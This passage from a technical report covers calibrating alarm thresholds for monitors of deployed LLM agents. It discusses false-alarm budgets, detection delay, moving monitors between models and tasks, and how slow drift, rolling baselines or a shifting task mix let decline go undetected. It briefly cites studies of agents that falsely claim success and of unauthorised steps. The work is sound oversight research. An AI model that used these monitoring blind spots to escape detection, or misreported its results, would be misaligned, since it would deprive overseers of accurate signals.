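where R is the number of healthy sessions times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the number of degraded sessions times the cost of a miss. This gives about 3.1 if a miss costs $100 and 2.4 if it costs $1,000. The same reasoning is behind Dhodapkar and Pishori's advice to set a lower threshold for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

Low precision can be acceptable when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. If a flagged session has probability p of being degraded, it is worth reviewing when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $10 to review and a miss costs $1,000, the break-even probability is about 1%, so alarms that are right 8% of the time would be well worth reviewing.

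That calculation assumes that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first. Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore or disable the monitor, so false alarms can also lead them to miss real degradation. A false alarm does more harm if it stops the agent, because the operator loses the interrupted work as well as the reviewer's time.

Operators who can't estimate the harm from a missed failure can set the threshold by how many alarms they have time to review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim success on tasks they have failed. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, a lightweight detector sent the highest-scoring 10% of runs to reviewers. This caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs sent were false alarms. The strongest model judge caught 13% with the same review load. About 7% of all runs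 were therefore false successes. If only 0.1% had been, at least 99% of the runs in a 10% review would be false alarms, however good the detector was.

Whichever method operators choose, they have to use recorded runs to estimate how the scores of healthy and degraded sessions are distributed.

### Counting delay instead of misses

A miss is hard to define for slow drift. If the decline continues, a monitor that runs every week, with some chance of an alarm each time, will almost certainly raise one eventually, so its miss rate falls towards zero at any threshold. The operator's loss depends on how long the alarm takes.

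If the agent in the earlier example, whose share of broken sessions rises from 5% to 15% over ten weeks, runs 1,000 sessions a week, it produces 10 extra broken sessions in the first week, 20 in the second, and so on. An alarm at the end of week 4 comes after 100 extra broken sessions, and one at the end of week 8 comes after 360. Doubling the delay multiplies the total by 3.6 because the number of extra broken sessions grows each week. After a sudden change of fixed size, doubling the delay would only double the total.

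Counting misses can lead the operator to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose a low threshold gives a false alarm every 10 weeks on average and catches this decline at the end of week 4. A high threshold gives one every 50 weeks and catches the decline at the end of week 8. Each false alarm costs $500 in engineer time, each extra broken session costs $10, and such a decline happens once a year. The low threshold then costs about $3,600 a year ($2,600 for false alarms and $1,000 for broken sessions), and the high one about $4,120 ($520 and $3,600). The high threshold would still look better on the two error rates alone, because both thresholds catch the decline and the high one raises fewer false alarms.

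Statisticians have long studied this trade-off. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the usual aim as minimizing the delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen minimum. If the change happens at time ν and the alarm comes at time T, the delay is the average of T − ν over the cases in which no alarm came before the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that no method has the shortest delay for every possible ν, so Lorden judged methods by their worst case.

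An alarm that comes before the change is a false alarm, even if a real failure follows. Counting it as a detection can make a poor monitor look good. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on model-generated coding sessions in which the first unauthorised step was labelled. A monitor with 847 text-matching rules flagged 86% of the sessions that went wrong, but over three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. The first alert came at the unauthorised step or within three steps after it in only 23% of the sessions it flagged, compared with an expected 24% for alerts at random times.

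Average delays can mislead too, because they often leave out the changes a monitor never caught. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared detectors that watch a model's output for the start of invented content. At the same false alarm rate, the best detector took 11 to 13 tokens and a simpler one took 31, but the 11 to 13 figure covers only the cases the best detector caught. A monitor that catches obvious failures quickly and misses every subtle one would have a short average delay by this measure. Operators therefore need both the average delay and the share of changes the monitor caught within a fixed time.

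Weaker changes also take longer to catch. Singh's second simulation raised the ages in the records gradually over ten days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised its first alarm after 2.0 days on average for a 20-year shift and after 7.4 days for a 5-year shift. The population stability index caught the smaller shift sooner, after 5.2 days, but it had raised eight times as many false alarms when nothing was changing. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a simulation of agents whose tools degrade unnoticed, the average delay rose from 1.0 to 5.1 observations as the warning signal weakened. The median for the weakest signal was 3, so a minority of long delays pulled the average up.

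These simulations have an exact moment of change from which to measure an alarm's delay. A slow decline in a deployed agent often has no such moment, because its first weeks look like ordinary variation. The operator can instead decide how large a decline is worth fixing and measure the delay from the week the average reaches that size. If that size is three extra broken sessions per hundred, the decline in the ten-week example reaches it in week 3, so an alarm in week 8 is five weeks late.

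## How should a threshold be set for a particular model and task type?

An operator usually has many healthy runs and few labelled failures. The standard way to set a threshold needs only the healthy runs. The operator chooses a false-alarm budget, β, such as 5% of healthy runs, and places the threshold so that new healthy runs should cross it no more often than that. The operator can find out how many failures the monitor catches at that threshold only by testing it on failures.

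### From healthy runs to a threshold

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect n healthy runs with the model, settings and type of task that the monitor will watch. Keep them separate from the runs used to build the score.
2. Score each run and record its peak, the highest score it reached at any step.
3. Sort the peaks from smallest to largest and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
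4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest peak, and raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds it.

With 39 healthy runs and a 5% budget, k is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the second-highest peak. If the three highest peaks were 2.9, 3.4 and 4.1, the threshold would be 3.4. A new healthy run's peak, ranked with the 39 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 40 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a 2 in 40, or 5%, chance. This assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely, but not that the scores follow a bell curve. A new model, tool or kind of request can break exchangeability.

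The rule also requires at least 1/β − 1 runs, which is 19 for a 5% budget and 99 for 1%. With 19 runs and a 5% budget, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest peak. With 18 runs, k is still 19, but there are only 18 peaks. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

The 5% is an average over all the healthy samples the operator might have collected. With the minimum of 19 runs, there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that the true false alarm rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is within the budget β. If the threshold is the highest peak, this number is at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − β), and the runs must be independent.

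| False-alarm budget | Healthy runs needed on average | Healthy runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Many heuristic scores, such as a count of repeated calls, take only a few values, so several runs may tie at the threshold. The monitor should then raise an alarm only when a score exceeds the threshold. Gao notes that ties make the rule more cautious in that case.

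The peak matters because a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Valid Early Detection* describes two alternatives to using the peak. A monitor can check one fixed step and ignore the rest, or it can divide the false-alarm budget among the steps. For a 50-step session and a 5% budget, dividing leaves 0.1% per step, and setting a threshold that strict takes at least 999 healthy runs, compared with 19 for a threshold on the peak. Using the peak also allows for neighbouring steps that resemble each other. In robotics, where the same method is common, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that only whole runs have to be exchangeable, not the time steps within them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise calibrates on full runs to limit the chance of a false alarm at any point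 in a new successful run.

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested a monitor that works alongside agents that schedule machine maintenance. It compares each estimate of a machine's remaining life with the estimates it recently accepted. When they set thresholds as if each window of sensor data were a separate observation, a 5% target produced alarms on 14.0% of clean windows in one engine dataset. Consecutive windows actually shared 29 of their 30 cycles. Each rejected window also left the monitor's record unchanged, so it judged the next window against outdated estimates and could reject that too. After they calibrated on whole engine histories, the rate across all the test data was 2.7%. An agent monitor that compares new behaviour with recently accepted behaviour has the same feedback problem.

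### One threshold against more elaborate methods

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared single thresholds with methods that model how scores develop over a run, using the same scores and calibration data. Two of the monitors used one calibrated threshold, set to meet the budget either on average or with high confidence. The other two were versions of the e-valuator, which trains a classifier for every step and turns the results into running evidence that an answer is going wrong.

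The first test was on mathematics problems, with a second language model scoring each step of the solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within budget, as did the e-valuators, except for one version that exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral. The e-valuators tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later than the single thresholds, which on average raised the alarm about halfway through. These averages cover only the solutions each monitor caught, so part of the gap may come from late alarms on solutions that the simpler monitors missed. On two collections of harmful outputs, the single thresholds were again faster, and each approach caught more in one of the collections.

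The choice of score made a bigger difference than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the second model's judgment with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no compute, detection at a budget of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. This is a reason to improve the signal before trying more complicated alarm rules. One weakness they name is that a single threshold ignores where in the run a score occurs. If healthy agents make more errors late in a session, the late steps determine the threshold, and an unusually bad start can stay below it.

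### Averages over many runs, and budgets by risk

A drift monitor often scores an average over many runs, so the quantile rule needs a lot of data. If each score averages 100 runs, collecting 19 healthy scores that share no runs takes 1,900 runs. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, needs fewer runs because it uses resampling. Its monitor converts the agent's written reasoning in each run into a vector. It then averages the baseline vectors and the vectors from the latest 100 runs separately, and scores how far the two averages differ in direction.

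To set the threshold, they draw a mock baseline and a mock set of recent runs, with replacement, from the approved baseline runs. They compute the score, repeat this 1,000 times, and take the quantile that matches the budget. They call this a matched bootstrap because the mock samples have the same sizes as the real ones. The sizes matter because the ordinary variation in the score is proportional to

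1/(baseline runs) + 1/(recent runs).

With 500 baseline runs and 100 recent ones, this is 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut splits the baseline in half and compares the halves, which gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 and understates the variation by a third. In their simulation, the shortcut flagged about 90% of healthy agents in the highest-risk tier, where the intended rate was 5%. With only 50 baseline runs, the shortcut overstates the variation, giving 0.08 instead of 0.03. In the lowest tier, it produced a threshold of 0.126, where the matched method gave about 0.052.

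Narayanan and Nagaraj set a different budget for each tier of risk.

| Risk tier | Minimum baseline runs | False-alarm budget per window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 500 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 1% |
| 3 (lowest) | 50 | 10% |

The order of the budgets is odd, because Tier 1, where a miss does the most harm, should usually be allowed the most false alarms. The budgets are defaults for balancing alert volume against sensitivity, and were not calculated from the harm that misses and false alarms cause.

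Their two-stage response is easier to defend. A score between the threshold and 1.5 times the threshold sends a sample of recent runs to a human reviewer, while a higher score, or a flag that persists too long, suspends the agent. Most false alarms therefore lead only to a review. In the simulation, all 10 healthy agents stayed below the threshold and all 7 altered ones scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. But the vectors were synthetic and the alterations were large, so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects slow drift. The resampling also treats runs as independent, and Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that the threshold may be too low if runs close together in time resemble each other.

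### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey's study is the most direct test of whether a calibrated monitor still works on a different model. It covers 2,823 agent sessions in 25 datasets, from three agent frameworks and four models (two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash). In about a thousand of them, Dubey injected a failure, such as a loop, a series of tool errors or a changed goal, at a known step.

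The basic monitor describes each step with 43 numbers, of which 32 summarise the text, 4 measure the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and 7 describe the action, including its delay, output length and any error. A small network with fixed random weights keeps a memory of earlier steps, and a linear layer, fitted only to healthy runs, uses that memory to predict the next step's numbers. The monitor measures how far each real step falls from the prediction, relative to the usual prediction error, and accumulates the excess with a method called CUSUM. It keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and actions, because averaging all 43 numbers would dilute a change confined to 4 of them, and takes the largest total as the score. Dubey sets the threshold from the peak scores of healthy runs. Fitting the monitor takes 1.7 seconds, so nearly all the work of moving it to a new model is collecting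 healthy runs.

Dubey calibrated the monitor on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planned failures. On Llama, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527, close to random flagging. When Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

The recalibration must have refitted the part of the monitor that predicts healthy steps, because AUROC improved and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. An operator who only raised the old monitor's threshold until 5% of Llama's healthy runs crossed it would have fixed the false alarms, but the monitor would probably have caught few failures. A new model therefore needs a new baseline first and then a new threshold. This also applies to a simpler monitor that measures distance from a healthy average, because its average and standard deviation were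 computed from the old model's runs.

Moving from the 7B to the 3B version of Qwen2.5 also gave a result at chance. The recalibrated monitor reached only 0.556 there, so healthy and failing runs may have been hard to tell apart. In another comparison, an apparent difference between models had more to do with how long runs continued after the failure began. At the same false-alarm budget, the monitor caught 38% of failures in Gemini's runs and 57% in Qwen's, but Gemini's runs had a median of only 4 steps left at that point, compared with 8 for Qwen's. Among failures with a similar number of steps left, the rates were 53% and 56%.

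Session length also affects which monitor to use. A simpler monitor that does not accumulate evidence beat the main one on two datasets of short sessions, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 on one. The same study's deterministic checks, which recompute totals and look for missing calls, use no baseline or threshold, so there is none to transfer between models. Dubey applied them unchanged to Llama, where they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 healthy sessions.

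The effect of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, is harder to assess. Dubey's normal sessions used 0.2. In sessions at 0.9, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even when its baseline came from the same temperature. In the comparison with the deterministic checks, however, its false alarm rate was similar at both temperatures, 17% at 0.2 (11 of 63 healthy runs) and 16% at 0.9 (6 of 38), while its detection rate fell from 54% to 40%. These samples are too small to isolate the effect of temperature, but all three false alarm rates are far above the 5% budget Dubey generally uses. Small baselines may be part of the reason. Dubey accepts baselines of as few as 15 healthy runs, and with 15, even a threshold set at the highest peak gives an expected false alarm rate of 1 in 16, or 6.3%.

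Dubey also tried the monitor on sessions that other researchers had collected. On AFTraj-2K, with 1,882 sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% budget. On ATBench, with 604 sessions, it had a similar AUROC of 0.779 but caught 31.1%. Dubey concludes that the ranking of runs transfers but the operating point, the pair of error rates at the chosen threshold, does not. The claim about ranking is too general, since the ranking collapsed between Qwen and Llama. The threshold also only partly explains the low detection rate on AFTraj-2K, because 61% of failures there ended within three steps of starting and the monitor caught none of these.

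### New tasks and updated models

A threshold can fail on new tasks even when the model stays the same. Gao audited monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and compared them with monitors that read only the visible history. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools. Each case was ten attempts at the same task, and it counted as flagged if any harmless attempt raised a false alarm. Gao set the thresholds on 100 cases to flag at most 10%, then tested them on 75 cases with different user tasks but the same model and settings. The activation monitor flagged 18.7% of the new cases, and two other monitors flagged 20.0%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would occur about 0.2% of the time, so an unlucky sample is not a good explanation.

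The activation monitor did keep to its budgets in two of Gao's other tests. The fourth test had only 23 independent healthy cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget with 95% confidence. Gao's procedure sets no threshold in that situation, so the monitor raised no false alarms, and Gao does not count this as a success.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger change after a smaller difference in tasks. The monitor compared an email agent's replies with the records the agent had read and flagged those with too much text in common. Xiao set the threshold using 192 legitimate replies, none of which crossed it. On another 192 replies to the same four kinds of request, but with new wording and record formats, the monitor flagged 7.8% of replies from GPT-6 Luna and 35.9% from GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol carried out legitimate requests to quote or reuse text far more reliably,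 which probably explains its higher rate and means that a better model can set off more false alarms. The 192 replies used to set the threshold also came from only 24 request templates. If each template counts as one independent case, 24 is too few to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within a 10% budget.

However, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a robot-monitoring study, found that failure scores on successful runs stayed similar between calibration tasks and new ones, and that thresholds transferred well in practice. A robot's tasks may have more in common than the jobs people give a general-purpose agent. Operators can check whether scores are similar across their own tasks by plotting the peak scores of healthy runs before sharing a threshold.

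A threshold may also need rechecking when the model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained activation monitors on two small open models and left them unchanged while applying up to 12 routine updates to each model. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered the monitors' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and Duan recommends rechecking monitors after it by default. These rates may not apply to telemetry, since a change inside the model need not alter its behaviour. A threshold's false alarm rate can change even when the AUROC is stable, so a quick check on healthy runs is worthwhile after quantisation as well.

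Operators of hosted models often can't see what kind of update the provider has made. Narayanan and Nagaraj take the strictest position, which is to suspend the agent when the provider releases a new version and restart it only with a new baseline and threshold. This is practical if the operator can generate healthy runs on test tasks, but difficult if those runs have to come from live use.

### The cost of 24 thresholds

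Setting a separate threshold for every combination of model and task, as these results might suggest, would require many healthy runs. An operator with 4 models and 6 types of task would have 24 combinations. At a 1% budget, each combination needs at least 99 healthy runs, or 2,376 in all. For 95% confidence in each combination, the total is 7,176.

At 200 sessions a week, spread evenly across the cells, collecting 2,376 runs would take 12 weeks. Real use is uneven, and a cell with 1% of the traffic would need almost a year, by which time the operator may have replaced the model. The agent could also drift during the collection, so the baseline would include some of the decline it is meant to help detect.

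False alarms also add up across cells. If the monitor checks one healthy run in each of the 24 cells and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm budget of about 0.2% per cell and more than 11,000 healthy runs in total.

One threshold for everything needs only 99 runs, but its 1% false alarm rate is an average over cells. Suppose bug fixes make up 90% of healthy runs and have a false alarm rate of 0.5%, while data analysis makes up the other 10% and has a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, but more than half of the false alarms come from data analysis. The threshold is also too high for bug fixes, so the monitor misses more of their failures. Gao found a similar imbalance on AgentDojo, where one monitor's false alarm rate was 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks in the Slack group, though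 that comparison is based on just two false alarms.

Coarser groups are the simplest compromise. If the operator keeps the 4 models apart but sorts the 6 types of task into 2 groups, there are 8 cells, which need 792 healthy runs at 1%. The operator should group tasks whose healthy runs score similarly. For Xiao's monitor, requests that call for copying belong together whether they concern emails or reports. The operator should choose the groups with one set of runs and calibrate with another, because groups chosen to fit the calibration runs will fit new runs less well.

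Normalised scores allow more sharing. For each cell, the operator estimates the average healthy peak and its standard deviation, and converts every peak to

(peak − cell average) / cell standard deviation.

The operator then pools the converted peaks and takes one quantile. If that quantile is 2.4, bug fixes with an average peak of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 get a threshold of 3.2, while data analysis with an average of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets a threshold of 7.6. *Hide-and-Seek* uses a related method within runs, measuring each score against the average and spread for that step, which also accounts for scores that normally rise during a run.

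Normalising works only if the cells have upper tails of the same shape. If data analysis occasionally produces very long but healthy sessions, data analysis will still exceed its false alarm budget. The estimates are also rough in small cells. A standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is typically off by about 14%, and for bell-shaped scores, underestimating it by that much raises a 1% false alarm rate to about 2.3%.

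Partial pooling reduces this error by combining a cell's own estimate with the average for similar cells. The cell's own estimate gets the weight n/(n + m), where n is its number of runs and m controls how quickly the weight grows as runs accumulate. Suppose a cell's average peak is 5.0, the average across similar cells is 3.0, and m is 30. After 10 runs, the weight is 0.25 and the combined estimate is 3.5. After 90 runs, if the cell's own average is still 5.0, the weight is 0.75 and the combined estimate is 4.5. The best m is the variance between runs within a cell divided by the variance between the cells' true averages, so cells with similar true averages rely more on the shared average. Partial pooling lacks the quantile rule's guarantee, so the operator should check the false alarm rate on runs left out of the calculation.

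The budget can also vary by task. A rare, low-risk task could have a budget of 10%, which needs 9 healthy runs, and would still produce few false alarms a week because it has few sessions. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal protection. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds separately for four agent benchmarks with a 10% budget for each, and its monitor caught an average of 56.1% of failures on one benchmark and 93.0% on another.

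On the evidence so far, each model should have its own threshold. The monitor failed when it was moved between the Qwen and Llama runs, even though the tasks and tools were the same. Task types can share a threshold more safely, provided that the operator has compared scores from healthy runs of each type.

### Were the healthy runs healthy?

All of this depends on the baseline runs being healthy, and task success is weak evidence of that. Huang and colleagues checked runs in a retail benchmark against five tool-use rules and found that 21 of the 265 runs marked successful (7.9%) had broken at least one.

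The damage depends on how the bad runs score. With 99 runs and a 1% budget, the threshold is the highest peak, so a single bad run can set it. If that run peaked at 9 and the healthy ones never passed 4, the monitor would miss every new failure that peaked between 4 and 9. With a 5% budget, the threshold is the fifth-highest peak, so a healthy run would still set it if the top four were bad. But if 8% of the runs were bad and all scored high, a bad run would set the threshold again. Bad runs with ordinary scores barely move the threshold, but the monitor can't detect failures like them.

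Narayanan and Nagaraj require people to read at least 10% of the baseline runs and mark the reasoning as acceptable. This check is reasonable for a large baseline but weak for a small one. If 8% of runs are bad, a random sample of 50 from a Tier 1 baseline of 500 has about a 2% chance of containing no bad runs, while a sample of 5 from a Tier 3 baseline of 50 has a 66% chance.

Reading the highest-scoring runs is more efficient, because they set the threshold. The reviewer may remove a run only for a fault visible in the work itself, such as a deleted test, and not for a strange score. Healthy runs sometimes score high too, and removing them would make the threshold too low.

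The operator also has to decide which runs count as "healthy". A monitor that predicts failure needs a baseline of successful runs, while one that detects drift needs the agent's usual mix of runs, including failures. If a coding agent has always failed a third of its bug fixes, a baseline of successes alone would leave out many of its longest and most error-prone sessions, and a drift monitor would raise alarms on behaviour that had not changed.

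None of these checks can show whether the agent's performance had already declined before the operator collected the baseline. To detect an earlier decline, the operator needs an outside reference, such as a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a record of the agent's earlier results on them.

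## Why can slow, consistent drift stay under a fixed alarm level?

An operator can collect a healthy baseline, set the threshold within the false-alarm budget, and still miss a steady decline for weeks. A monitor that judges each day separately ignores the pattern across days. A slow rise also takes a long time to reach the threshold, and may never reach it if the operator keeps updating the baseline. A change in the mix of tasks can also cancel out a decline that affects every type of task.

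### Judging each observation alone

The simplest fixed threshold compares the latest score with a limit and ignores all earlier scores. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the control charts described earlier, known as Shewhart charts, work this way.

Suppose healthy scores follow a bell curve and the limits are three standard deviations above and below its mean. If the mean shifts by δ standard deviations and stays there, each new observation raises an alarm with probability

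p = Φ(δ − 3) + Φ(−δ − 3),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As before, the average run length is 1/p. For a shift of half a standard deviation, p is 0.0062 + 0.0002 = 0.0064, and the average run length is about 155.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm per observation | Average run length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 370 |
| 0.25 | 0.36% | 281 |
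| 0.5 | 0.64% | 155 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 2 | 16% | 6 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 |

The monitor takes an average of five months to detect the half-deviation shift with one observation a day, and three years with one a week. An alarm is also weak evidence of a shift, because over 155 days the monitor has a 63% chance of raising one on the shifted agent and a 34% chance on a healthy agent.

Averaging the daily scores makes the shift much easier to detect. The average of 36 independent daily scores has a sixth of the standard deviation of a single score, so a shift of half a standard deviation in the daily scores is three standard deviations for the average. If the operator averages each week's seven scores and sets the limits to give the same number of false alarms, about one a year, the monitor catches the shift after about 46 days instead of 155.

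Engineers often add rules about runs of points to a Shewhart chart. One of the Western Electric rules, which NIST lists, raises an alarm when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the mean. After the half-deviation shift, 69% of points lie above the old mean, and the first run of eight comes after 59 observations on average. These rules also cause more false alarms. With the full Western Electric set, a healthy process sets one off about every 92 points instead of every 371.

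A fixed per-step threshold can also miss problems within a single session. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes an agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, that finished adjusting a computer's volume at step 4 but continued with plausible-looking confirmation steps. None of these steps crossed the per-step threshold. The monitor raised an alarm at step 6 only because it also added up weak deviations. This is one selected trace, and the agent was doing too much rather than getting worse.

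### A rise of 0.1 points a day

A lasting shift at least gives the monitor the same chance of raising an alarm every day, whereas with a gradual rise that chance starts very low and grows slowly.

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and 5% of them return errors. If calls fail independently, the daily error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is 5 + 3 × 1.54 = 9.6%, so the monitor raises an alarm on any day with 20 or more errors. Now suppose the underlying error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. It passes the limit on day 47, when it reaches 9.7%, almost twice the original rate. By then, the agent has made about 226 more failed calls than it would have at 5%.

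Random variation usually sets off the alarm sooner.

| Day | Underlying error rate | Chance of an alarm that day | Chance of at least one alarm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 2% | 9% |
| 20 | 7.0% | 7% | 41% |
| 22 | 7.2% | 9% | 50% |
| 30 | 8.0% | 18% | 84% |
| 40 | 9.0% | 34% | 99% |
| 47 | 9.7% | 48% | Over 99.9% |

The median first alarm comes on about day 22, when the error rate has risen by almost half. An operator could easily dismiss an alarm on that day as false, because the error rate is back under the limit the next day nine times in ten, and there is a 54% chance that the next five days all pass without another alarm.

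To avoid such alarms, some monitors, such as Rath's stability index, raise an alarm only after three bad readings in a row. If the tool-error monitor required three days in a row above the limit, the median alarm would come on about day 50. The day the mean crosses the limit is therefore a good estimate of when the first persistent alarm will come, but a poor estimate of when the first alarm will come.

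If the error rate rises only 0.02 percentage points a day, the mean doesn't cross the alarm level until day 232. The median first alarm comes on about day 62, when the error rate is 6.2%. That rate is lower than the 7.2% in the faster case, but the drift has lasted longer, so the agent has made more extra errors (78, compared with 51). A healthy agent would also have a 15% chance of a false alarm in those 62 days, so some of these alarms would have occurred without the drift.

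A trend rule doesn't help much when drift is this slow. NIST lists one that raises an alarm when six points in a row trend upwards. Values from six healthy days are in rising order about 1 time in 720, ignoring ties. A drift of 0.1 points a day is only a fifteenth of the daily standard deviation, so it raises that chance only to about 1 in 420.

Telemetry probably varies more in real use than in this example, because tool errors tend to come in clusters. If the operator measured a standard deviation of 3 points on healthy days, the limit would be 14% and the mean would need 90 days to reach it.

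Operators can also choose a fixed level unrelated to normal variation. Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* offers alerts for "quality drift" in agents, and its example alert fires when average task success falls below 80% over 30 minutes. An agent that starts at 92% and loses 0.1 percentage points a day takes 120 days to fall to that level. Such an alert is useful if 80% is the worst performance the operator will accept, but it detects gradual decline late.

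### A baseline that follows the drift

In the tool-error example, the monitor compares every day with the original 5%. AWS advises against a fixed baseline like this, because agents change legitimately as people use and develop them, and a baseline frozen at deployment will "eventually flag every day as anomalous". It recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, with weekly windows for agents that operators are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

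A rolling baseline can absorb the decline it is supposed to reveal. Suppose the score rises by r every day and the baseline is the mean of the previous W days. Those days are 1, 2, …, W days old, so their average age is (W + 1)/2 days. The baseline is therefore behind today's score by

gap = r(W + 1)/2.

The gap stays the same for as long as the drift continues at a steady rate. With a rise of 0.1 points a day and a seven-day window, it is 0.1 × 8/2 = 0.4 points.

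| Day | Underlying error rate | Gap from a frozen baseline | Gap from a 30-day baseline | Gap from a 7-day baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 5 points | 1.55 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 15% | 10 points | 1.55 points | 0.4 points |
| 200 | 25% | 20 points | 1.55 points | 0.4 points |

An exponential average behaves the same way. It has no fixed window, and instead moves a fraction λ of the way towards each new score. Let g be the gap between today's score and yesterday's baseline. The baseline closes λg of this gap, and tomorrow's score adds r, so tomorrow's gap is

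g − λg + r.

The gap stops changing when λg = r, so it settles at r/λ. With λ = 0.25 and a rise of 0.1 points a day, that is again 0.4 points.

A gap of 0.4 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. According to the first table, a gap of that size shortens the average wait for an alarm only from 370 days to about 280, even if the error rate has reached 25%. The wait could be longer if the monitor also recomputes its limit from the rolling baseline. On day 200, the seven-day baseline would be 24.6%, and a limit three standard deviations above it would be 33.7%.

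A longer window works better. With 30 days, the gap is about one standard deviation, which gives an alarm roughly every 45 days. The window would have to cover about 92 days for the gap itself to reach the original margin of 4.6 points. A short window also gives the monitor only a few chances to detect a sudden change. If the error rate jumps by 2 points and stays there, the seven-day baseline catches up completely by the eighth day, and an alarm is unlikely if none has occurred by then.

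AWS says that automatically updating baselines catch drift that static thresholds miss. This can be true when changes are small but fast compared with the window, especially if the static threshold is loose. The claim is false for a rise as slow as the one in the example, which the original 5% baseline would catch within weeks.

NIST gives nearly the opposite advice. Because a control chart compares present performance with past performance, changing its limits frequently "would negate any usefulness". NIST would recalculate them only for a good reason, such as a major change to the process or at least 30 more points with no known changes to the process. Slow drift meets the second condition because nobody knows that anything has changed. If the tool-error baseline contained 30 healthy days and the operator added the first 30 days of drift, the limit would rise from 9.6% to 10.7%.

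AWS's concern is still reasonable, because a frozen baseline becomes useless once the operator has deliberately changed how the agent works. However, a shift in behaviour doesn't by itself show whether the agent has improved, declined or changed harmlessly. An operator can keep a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and a frozen one to detect slow drift, and replace the frozen one only after a declared change.

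Monitors that predict the next step from recent steps can also miss slow drift. If a monitor predicts that today's error rate will equal yesterday's, it is wrong by only 0.1 points a day during the rise, apart from noise. If it extends the recent trend, it is right on average, so its errors don't reveal the drift. That is why Dubey's monitors of per-step surprise missed slow goal changes.

### When the mix of tasks changes

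So far, the monitored average has risen, though slowly. It can also stay still while the agent gets worse at everything it does.

Suppose the 200 daily calls come from bug fixes and data analysis, and data analysis produces more errors even when the agent is healthy.

| | Share of calls before | Error rate before | Share of calls after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 75% | 3% | 90% | 4% |
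| Data analysis | 25% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| All calls | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The error rate has risen by a third on bug fixes and by more than a quarter on data analysis, but the overall rate is still 5% because the agent now does more of the easier work. At the new mix of tasks, the higher error rates add 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 points to the overall rate, while the change of mix subtracts 0.15 × (11 − 3) = 1.2 points. No threshold on the overall rate can detect this decline in performance.

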